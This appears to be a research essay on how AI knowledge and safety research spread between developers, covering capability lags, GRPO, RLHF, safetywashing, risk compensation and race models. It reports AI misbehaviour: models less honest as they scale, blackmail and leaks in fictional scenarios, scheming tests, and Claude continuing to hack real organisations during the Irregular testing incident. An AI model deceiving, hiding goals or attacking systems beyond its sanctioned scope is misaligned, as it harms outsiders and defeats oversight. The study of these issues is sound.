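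Distillation transfers capabilities more readily than safety behaviour because the developer copying a model chooses which questions to ask it. A developer that trains its model on a rival model's answers to a million programming problems will get a model that programs better, but it will get the rival model's cautious behaviour only if it also asks questions that elicit it.

### How quickly rivals catch up

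The most careful estimates compare open models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI measured this gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one rather than come within the margin of error. On an average day the closed models led by 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

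The same method gave an earlier estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI warns that both the current figure and the method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers put more effort into the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, and also asked them to attack simulated networks from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The institute puts the lag at four to seven months,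 down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and it says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities.

Other measurements give longer lags. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to the British institute, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills.

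| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models on many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open models and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open and closed models on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
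| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The trend is unclear. The British figures suggest that the cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but they end before open developers had a chance to match two closed models that made unusually large jumps in April 2026. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest model was still well below the latest closed ones. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be part of the reason.

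The leaders also overtake one another quickly. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between the end of that lead and June 2026. They stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest, o1, stayed for 98 days. Some of them beat the previous leader by less than the margin of error. A company's lead can also last much longer than seven weeks, because a new leading model often comes from the same company as the last one. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced its own o1-mini, and its GPT-5 replaced o3-pro.

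### Why a short lag is weak evidence of spillover

Two companies that read the same academic papers, buy similar chips and hire from the same universities will often reach the same result at about the same time, even if neither learns anything from the other. The lag between them is then short although K is zero. K can also be large when the lag is long, if a follower copies everything it can but lacks the chips to train a model of the same size.

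The length of a training run makes the very short lags look more like independent discovery. Epoch AI gives three months as a plausible time for a large run, so a rival that started work only when a new model came out, and matched it after four months, would have had one month to work out the method and test it. Distillation might make this possible, or the rival may have had a head start. *How far behind are open models?* measures a lag of 4.3 months between the preview of o1 and DeepSeek R1 on one benchmark threshold. This is about as fast as copying could plausibly be, and it is the lag one would expect if DeepSeek had already been working on reasoning.

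MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power on experiments than on the final training of their models. Epoch AI argues that they wouldn't need to if they could simply take over the leaders' findings. It concludes that copying helps, but not enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power, especially as the rich laboratories also copy from the poor ones.

### One technique, traced

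Specific techniques give better evidence, because developers sometimes say in writing where they got them. DeepSeek was less than a year old when it published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in February 2024. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better ones more likely. The usual method at the time needed a second large model to predict how well each attempt ought to do. GRPO dispenses with it. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score is compared with the rest of the group:

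advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

For example, if two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training pushes the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. The method needs less compute and memory because there is no second model to train and store.

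Seven months after DeepSeek published GRPO, Alibaba reported using the algorithm to train Qwen2.5-Math. In June 2025, Mistral reported using GRPO, with several changes, to train Magistral, its first reasoning model. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 describes using another DeepSeek invention, a way of reducing the memory a model needs for long texts. All three companies credit DeepSeek, so they didn't discover these methods independently.

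Even here, the citations don't measure how much the finding was worth. Alibaba and Mistral would have used another algorithm if DeepSeek had not published GRPO, and K is only the difference between the two. All these adopters also publish their methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say much less about how they train their models, so they may use GRPO, or something close to it, without outsiders knowing.

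### Does safety research travel as far?

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found that 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from five large companies and six universities, or about one in eight, were on safety and reliability. The companies' research increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, with less attention to problems that appear once people are using a model.

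No comparable count exists of the research that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues note that there can be good reasons for secrecy, such as not telling attackers how a safeguard works. They therefore also asked which kinds of research companies have a reason to do, whether or not they publish it. Three areas seemed to have both few published papers and little incentive for companies to work on them: deliberately building misaligned models to study them, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and systems that are safe by design. Companies are probably doing little work in these areas, rather than doing it and withholding the results.

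Developers' system cards, which describe how they tested a model, are one place to see whether they use safety work from new organisations. Apollo Research, founded in Britain in 2023, designs tests for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goal and hides this from the people in charge. The system cards for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) report results from Apollo, which had advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Opus 4. Gray Swan, a company started by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, runs contests in which people try to break through a model's safeguards. OpenAI's system card for o3-mini (January 2025) describes a test on Gray Swan's platform, and Anthropic reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

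So two of the largest developers took up methods from organisations that were about two years old or less. This is faster than most people would expect, given how little safety research customers ask for. But these methods spread differently from GRPO. Alibaba and Mistral learned to use DeepSeek's method themselves and built it into the training of their models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic brought in specialists to examine models they had already trained. If they paid for this, the fee must be subtracted from K, and if they never learned to run the tests without help, the knowledge stayed mostly with the supplier.

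Safety work also spreads unevenly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* uses GLM-5.2 as its example of a model that is only a few months behind the best on capability but far behind on safety. Z.ai could read the same 80 papers as everyone else, so a shortage of published findings is unlikely to be the main explanation. Either the developers of open models have less reason to use the findings, or the most effective safeguards stop working once people can download the model. Both explanations fit the sceptics' premise about uneven adoption, and both weaken the case for helping a new laboratory merely because it publishes.

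### Competition law and joint safety work

Developers could also pass safety findings to each other directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways they could collaborate, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, exchanging alignment methods, sharing computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. All of these involve competitors talking to each other about their products, which competition law is meant to discourage.

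The legal risk varies with the type of cooperation. An agreement to pause looks most like an offence, because companies that jointly hold back a product are restricting output, whatever their reasons. Exchanging alignment methods could reveal how a company trains its models or when it plans to release them. Felstead also considers price fixing and market division, such as two laboratories agreeing to stay out of each other's areas for safety reasons. Testing a rival's finished model seems less legally risky, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

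Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies from cooperating, even if they would win. Official guidance used to reduce this uncertainty. From 2000, the two American competition agencies told companies that cooperation between competitors could benefit consumers and explained how they would judge it, but they withdrew this guidance in 2024. The same year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination are allowed. Nobody has measured how much joint research the law has prevented, and companies that don't want to cooperate can use it as an excuse.

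Felstead proposes relief through new guidance from the agencies and legislation modelled on existing laws about joint research and information sharing. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition, and companies that register the venture risk paying only the actual damages instead of three times that amount. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from competition claims when they shared information about cyber threats with one another. A similar law for AI could protect exchanges about dangerous model behaviour without protecting agreements on prices or release dates.

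How much this would help new developers depends on who can take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an arrangement for sharing safety information, but Felstead lists only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, and few details of the arrangement are public. Legal protection for such a group would spread findings among incumbents and could leave entrants further behind. A law that protected publication to everyone, or required the group to admit any developer that contributed, would avoid this. Changing the law would not, however, make companies trust each other more or lose less when a partner doesn't reciprocate, both of which Askell and colleagues say make companies readier to cooperate.

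### Measured spillovers in other industries

Economists have had to separate learning (K) from business stealing (B) for decades, because research seems to have no spillovers if the two cancel out. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated them by measuring two kinds of closeness among about 700 American firms between 1981 and 2001.

They measured closeness in technology from the share of each firm's patents in each of several hundred technical classes, and closeness in the product market from the share of its sales in each industry. The basic formula is the same for both. For firms i and j, with shares s in each class k:

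closeness of i and j = Σₖ sᵢₖsⱼₖ ÷ √(Σₖ sᵢₖ² × Σₖ sⱼₖ²)

Two firms' closeness in technology is 1 if they have identical shares of patents in each class and 0 if they have no class in common. A firm with half its patents in chips and half in software has a closeness of 0.71 to a firm with all its patents in software. Each firm then gets two totals of all other firms' research, one weighted by closeness in technology and the other by closeness in the product market.

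The method works because the two kinds of closeness often differ. IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola all had similar patents, but IBM competed with Apple in personal computers, and Intel with Motorola in chips. If knowledge spreads, more research by Intel should make IBM more productive. More research by a pure product rival should lower a firm's market value without making it less productive. The data fit this pattern. To check that the cause was other firms' research, rather than firms in a promising field all spending more at once, the economists used changes in federal and state tax credits, which altered the cost of research for reasons unrelated to any one firm's prospects.

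Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated that extra research had a social return of about 55 per cent, compared with a private return of about 21 per cent to the firm that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015. It found that spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, after a temporary rise during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004, and that the social return was about four times the private one.

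Applying these numbers to a new AI laboratory would be a mistake. In the 2013 study, smaller firms had lower social returns because they tend to work in technical niches where few others can use what they find. Even those firms were publicly listed, unlike Flapping Airplanes. The estimates also count only effects on other firms' output and value and omit public risk (R), so a finding that helped ten rivals build a more dangerous system would count as a pure gain.

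The closest comparison of research that reduces harm with research that doesn't comes from energy and transport. In *Knowledge Spillovers from Clean and Dirty Technologies*, Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2014) counted how often later patents cited clean inventions, such as wind turbines and electric cars, and dirty ones, such as those for coal plants and petrol engines. After adjusting for other differences between the patents, they found that the clean ones received 43 per cent more citations. They attribute much of this gap to clean technologies being newer, because an early discovery in a new field gives later inventors more to build on than another refinement of the petrol engine does.

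Safety research is also young, as Trout stressed, so it may have a similar advantage. But a wind turbine replaces a coal plant, whereas a safety method is usually added to a capable model and may make that model easier to sell. Clean inventions also had customers, partly because governments taxed or restricted pollution, so later inventors had a reason to build on them. The law requires patents to disclose how an invention works, but AI developers can keep a training method secret. A comparison based on what they publish would miss the capability findings they value most, and could easily make safety research appear to spread further just because companies are more willing to talk about it.

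### The missing estimate for AI

No published study appears to have estimated knowledge spillovers between AI developers directly, let alone separately for safety and capability research. A researcher could adapt the method of Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, but most of its inputs would have to change. Closeness in technology could be measured from the techniques that developers describe in their technical reports and from where their staff used to work, instead of from patents. Closeness in the product market could be measured from records of which models customers switch between. Each developer would have to report its spending on safety and capability research separately, with some rule for methods like GRPO that serve both.

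The most important choice in such a study is which outcomes to measure. For capability research, a natural choice is how much computing power a developer needs to reach a given test score, since findings from rivals should reduce it. For safety research, profit and market value would be poor guides. The study would need something like the rate at which outside testers get past a model's safeguards, measured in the same way for every developer over several years. It would also need an event that changed one developer's research for reasons unrelated to the others, such as a grant of computing time awarded by lottery among similar applicants. Dated internal records of when a team first tried a method and where it had heard of it would separate copying from independent discovery, but only the companies have these records, and they have no obvious reason to share them.

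## Whether spreading safety research lowers risk

A safety finding may not make the public safer even if it reaches every developer. It can make AI systems more capable or encourage developers to take more risks, and the research itself can cause accidents. Each of these adds to public risk (R), and a company that works only on safety can cause all of them.

### How an alignment method became a product

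The sceptics' main example is RLHF, which they blame for bringing ChatGPT forward. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on it. Since 2015 he had thought training on human ratings was the simplest plausible way to align an AI system. He expected basic versions to have problems, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges. But most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical in any form, so he set out to show that it worked.

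Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, and the first experiments that year went surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models looked unpromising, but a team led by Geoffrey Irving completed its first language project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which improved the method until it seemed ready for products, and some members began adding it to them. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

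He still defends the work, arguing that researchers can't learn how RLHF fails without building it and that several more ambitious methods use the same parts. He also thinks that others would have developed it as models improved, and that safety researchers account for little of the field's progress because they are few and focus little on speeding it up. His "wild guess" is that his own work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

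A critic who replied to Christiano thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had helped capability research as much as $10 billion of extra investment would, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Their views were closer than they first seemed. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that this might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic then suggested that money drawn in by ChatGPT speeds up general AI three to five times as much as other AI investment, which would raise the estimate to three to ten weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had intensified the race far more than this.

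RLHF was only partly to blame for those weeks, since OpenAI also chose to release ChatGPT to the public for free. Anthropic had already trained a similar assistant but kept it for research. The critic's best evidence that RLHF mattered was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he considered too badly behaved to be a viable product. However, he was guessing that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

Another commenter thought Christiano's defence undermined itself, because if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner or differently, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. His logic is right, but it also applies to the harm, since RLHF could have made AI more dangerous by arriving early even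 if it was bound to arrive.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

RLHF is a single case, but Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a wider pattern in *Safetywashing* by testing whether models get better at safety tests just by becoming more capable. They combined 12 capability tests into one score, the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models they studied. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

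| What the test measures (a higher score is safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Everyday moral knowledge | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Quality of conversation, used as a test of alignment | 79% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 78% |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −43% to −28% |
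| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (three tests) | −88% to −81% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the first four safety tests correlated with capability about as strongly as capability tests do with each other. Ren and colleagues found this problem in around half of the safety benchmarks. They call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a more capable model as progress on safety because its score on such a test has gone up.

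These correlations show that more capable models score better on some safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. A high correlation is still a reason not to fund a company working on the problem a test measures, because the next generation of models will probably improve on that problem without the company's help.

More recent studies also find that greater capability doesn't by itself make models behave better. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured accuracy (whether a model's beliefs are true) separately from honesty (whether its statements match its beliefs). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87 per cent) but less honest (−60 per cent). *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no correlation (about 10 per cent) between how highly users rated a model and how well it avoided dangerous behaviour. *Safety,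 or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more academic knowledge completed more tasks for customers but were more likely to use blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios.

Other results cast doubt on the tests themselves. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One version of a popular bias test behaved more like a test of reasoning, and it is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* and found that many tests that had passed that paper's check barely correlated with one another, though the jailbreak tests did correlate.

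Small samples can also mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues seemed to find that models better at recognising safe behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks (−64 per cent), but with 18 models the relation disappeared (2 per cent). They also found that a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would have beaten five of 21 real models on the main score of one benchmark. A government that paid new companies for raising such a score could easily pay for no improvement in safety.

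### An exchange rate between safety and speed

Some researchers want safety work to avoid any measurable gain in general capability. In a forum debate about this standard, one participant proposed a rule that allows a trade:

value of a project = safety gained − X × acceleration caused

X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. Suppose one project yields 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration, and another yields 1 unit of safety and no acceleration. The first is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9. If X is above 10, the first does more harm than good.

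The participant who proposed the rule thinks safety research usually speeds up AI progress only slightly. If a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and took no care to avoid side effects, he expects they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. He guesses that 10 per cent more capability researchers would speed it up by about 3 per cent. His critics cite RLHF as a counterexample.

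The critics' better objection is that researchers would use the rule to judge their own work. Someone who enjoys a project, or whose employer profits from it, can easily settle on a low value for X. A ban on measurable capability gains is harder to interpret in one's own favor, because an outsider can check whether a method improves scores on general tests. But the ban would rule out the project with 10 units of safety, and most useful safety work improves a product at least slightly, as work on hallucinations does.

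Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring the trade-off between safety and performance for each design, in conditions as close as possible to real use. It predicts that many safer designs will reduce performance somewhat, and that a few will improve both. Such measurements would help estimate a single model's safety and capability, but not X, which depends on how dangerous it is for the whole field to move faster. The rule also counts acceleration only as a harm. Users benefit when better models arrive sooner, and a full account would weigh that benefit (C) against the added risk.

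### When safer tools make developers bolder

A safety method that adds nothing to capability can still fail to reduce risk if developers respond by taking more chances. Economists call this risk compensation. A driver with better brakes may drive faster and give up some of the safety the brakes provide.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to companies competing to build AI. Each company chooses how much performance to aim for, and higher performance brings a higher chance of disaster. A safety discovery makes every level of performance less dangerous, but companies then have more reason to aim higher because doing so adds less risk than before. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, reports that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a discovery.

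In a hypothetical example, a developer worth $50 billion would lose everything in an accident. A careful release has a 1 per cent chance of causing one, and a fast release has a 4 per cent chance. A new safeguard halves both figures. Without the safeguard, a fast release adds 3 percentage points of risk and $1.5 billion in expected losses for the owners. With it, a fast release adds 1.5 points and $750 million. Whether the developer moves fast depends on how much extra profit it would make by doing so.

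| Extra profit from moving fast | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Careful, 1% risk | Careful, 0.5% risk |
| $1 billion | Careful, 1% risk | Fast, 2% risk |
| $2 billion | Fast, 4% risk | Fast, 2% risk |

In the middle row, the safeguard doubles the risk because it halves the danger of each release but leads the developer to choose one that is four times as dangerous. If an accident would cost outsiders $1 trillion, their expected loss rises from $10 billion to $20 billion.

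A new competitor could shift a developer from the top row to the middle one by raising the profit from moving fast. The developer also ignores the $1 trillion in harm to outsiders. If it had to pay for that harm too, moving fast with the safeguard would cost it almost $16 billion in expected losses, and it would stay careful in all three rows. Regulation or liability could therefore preserve the benefit of safety research that competition would otherwise use up.

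In the bottom row, the risk falls because a developer that is already going as fast as it can cannot respond to the safeguard by speeding up. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes that a small safety improvement may help most when developers are reckless and least when they are fairly careful. It adds that a safety discovery could lead researchers to new technology that makes higher performance possible. Even a reckless developer could then offset some of the safety benefit by pursuing it.

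The example overstates how easily total risk can rise, because the developer has only two speeds to choose from. In the full model, total risk rises only if the safety improvement works equally well at every level of performance and the winner of the race depends on performance in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination very unlikely in practice. Developers are much more likely to offset some or all of the safety benefit.

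In other fields, a review by Hedlund found risk compensation in some settings but not others, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Whether it occurred depended on whether people could see the safety measure, thought it worked, had a reason to change their behaviour and controlled the situation. All four conditions seem to hold for an AI developer, which tests its own safeguards, profits from speed and sets its own release dates. But nearly all the research concerns people risking their own health, so it may not apply to a developer's managers, who mostly risk other people's.

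Some experimental evidence also suggests that competition changes how people treat risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Company boards may behave differently because they have more to gain and lose than players in a game.

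When a new method provides the same safety with less slowdown, its effect on risk depends on how the developer makes decisions. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If a company will accept a slowdown of at most 5 per cent, the new method gives more protection for the same slowdown, and the public gets the full benefit. If the company instead has a level of risk it will tolerate, the method lets it reach that level at a higher speed, and the risk to the public stays the same. Companies that adopt safeguards to satisfy regulators, staff or journalists follow neither pattern. They choose whatever satisfies those people with the least sacrifice, even if another method would prevent more harm.

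Redwood Research also suggests that capability research could help, because a developer with a comfortable lead gains less from moving still faster and so may spend more of its time on safety. But Redwood adds that capability advances leak to other companies, which shrinks the lead.

### Making a dangerous system fit to sell

Safety research may also make it worthwhile to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release. For example, nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills a child. If researchers fix that fault, the manufacturer can sell the robot, which may still have dangers the researchers haven't found.

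Suppose the $50 billion developer expects $2 billion in profit from releasing a new model. It will release the model if the chance of an accident is below 4 per cent, since $2 billion is 4 per cent of $50 billion. The chance is 5 per cent, so the developer doesn't release it. Then a safety company publishes a method that cuts the chance to 3 per cent, and the developer releases the model. The public's expected loss from the model rises from zero to $30 billion.

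The usual reply is that the developer would soon have released the model anyway. Christiano argues that when developers run into a problem that RLHF can fix, they will use RLHF later or find a cruder remedy. If the developer's own engineers would soon have reduced the chance to just under 4 per cent, the public would have faced a loss of almost $40 billion, so the published method saves nearly $10 billion.

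The case for spreading safety research is strongest when dangers grow gradually, so that each improvement prevents some harm. It is weaker if a model can pass every test and then suddenly become dangerous, perhaps because it has learned to recognise tests. Research that removes only the visible faults would then give developers unjustified confidence. The safest research to publish is therefore the kind that reveals hidden faults, because it makes a bad model harder to release.

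### When a safety test causes the accident

In 2026, safety testing harmed outsiders. Irregular, an Israeli start-up founded in 2023, tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks, so that developers know what safeguards they need. The models normally attack invented targets on a network disconnected from the internet. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that an error by Irregular left models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta with internet access, and that the models then hacked real organisations. Google later disclosed a breach too.

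The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into outside organisations. The six runs made up three incidents. The models generally mistook the real computers for part of the exercise, but in four of the six runs Claude continued after coming across evidence that its target was real.

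The companies describe the cause slightly differently. Anthropic cited a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left machines connected to the internet while the models were told they had no access, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. OpenAI said that Irregular had set up the test environment incorrectly. Meta said it learned of the problem from Irregular and was investigating, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with the firm.

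Irregular accepts that it made a mistake, but denies that any model used a sophisticated attack to escape a secure environment. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in August that the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, he said in November that the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been configured. He said the firm corrected this the same day, but that does not establish how long the fault had gone unnoticed.

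Irregular has been less open about the scale of the problem. In early August it wouldn't tell Martin whether other clients were affected. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all four developers in late July, but they disclosed the breaches separately, with Google last. Irregular's report on the incidents gave no total, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused it of "marketing spin".

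Some specialists thought the press had exaggerated, since the models were doing what the testers had asked. Even so, someone should have watched for outside traffic and stopped the tests at once. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, said that firms like Irregular are necessary but need better safeguards.

The incidents are evidence against the usual view that new safety suppliers are harmless. Irregular doesn't train frontier models, and its findings could prevent far worse attacks. But it worked for four of the largest developers, so one error in its methods affected all of them. As a supplier gains clients, both its knowledge and its mistakes spread further. The organisations that were hacked had no part in the tests, so their losses belong in R unless someone compensates them.

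### Which safety research is most likely to help

The evidence is too limited to quantify how much different kinds of safety research reduce risk, but it supports a rough ranking from most to least likely to do so.

1. Research that detects deception and other hidden misbehaviour, including much of interpretability. More capable models don't seem to become more honest by themselves, so developers can't just wait for the problem to go away. A bad result also gives a developer a reason to delay, which works against risk compensation.

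2. Safeguards against misuse, and methods for monitoring and restricting models that may be untrustworthy. More capable models know more that could help an attacker, and these methods add little to capability. They rank lower because they can make a dangerous model safe enough to sell while leaving much of the danger in place.

3. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Developers and governments need the results, but the tests can hurt outsiders directly. With independent checks that the test network is really isolated, this work might rank second.

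4. Methods that make models follow instructions better, such as improvements to RLHF. They prevent real failures and may be needed for more ambitious methods. But they also make products more attractive, and developers have every reason to pay for them without help from a new company.

5. Work that makes models more knowledgeable or accurate and counts this as safety. It can prevent ordinary mistakes, but larger models tend to improve in these ways anyway. The likely benefit to public safety is close to zero, and it is negative if the work speeds up the race.

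## What one more frontier developer does to speed and risk

A new developer can make AI more or less dangerous without publishing any research, because its rivals respond to its presence. Any harm this causes counts towards the newcomer's added public risk (R). Nobody has seen enough races to build frontier AI to measure this response. The evidence consists of mathematical models of what would happen if companies behaved in certain ways, and one experiment with volunteers.

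### Why more rivals can mean less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus s is highest builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

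In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival. On the other hand, if the team wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. It wins one time in n, so this costs it ε/n on average. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

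s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or they take full precautions if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams, 67 per cent for three, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten.

In this version, adding a team encourages cutting corners by lowering the expected harm to a team that does it, not by raising the reward. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it wins less often against more rivals. The added risk shrinks quickly, from 17 percentage points for the third team to about one for the tenth.

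The result can even reverse if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Strong teams then take few risks, because they will probably win anyway, and only weak teams gamble. With more teams, a weak one is less likely to win. If e is 0.5 and μ is 5, so that skill matters far more than cutting corners, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 3 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. If μ is 1, the chance instead rises from 56 per cent with two teams to 72 per cent with five.

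Advocates of limits can therefore cite this model only if they also think that skipping precautions speeds up a team's work a lot relative to skill. The model also draws every team's capabilities from the same range, which makes every newcomer a serious contender, and few real start-ups are.

### Splitting the same resources more ways

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If another firm enters but the industry's total resources, such as researchers and computing power, stay fixed, more of them go to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is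 more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Discovery Loop looks partly like a case of this kind because its founders and funders have ties to Google. But it also raised money from other investors, some of whom might not otherwise have invested in AI.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms. Below that number, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI, but above it, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

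Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose reaching AGI safely is worth $100 billion to the firm that gets there first and nothing to its rival. A catastrophe would be as bad for each firm as losing $200 billion, and its probability is 40 per cent whichever firm wins. The winner's expected loss is then $20 billion (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20), and its rival's is $80 billion (0.4 × 200). Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects its rival to build it will try to get there first.

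Making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter the race. If it cost each firm $2,000 billion, the winner could expect to lose $740 billion and the loser $800 billion, so winning would still be better by $60 billion, as before. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result for the timing of deployment. The cost of the catastrophe is part of every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares its options.

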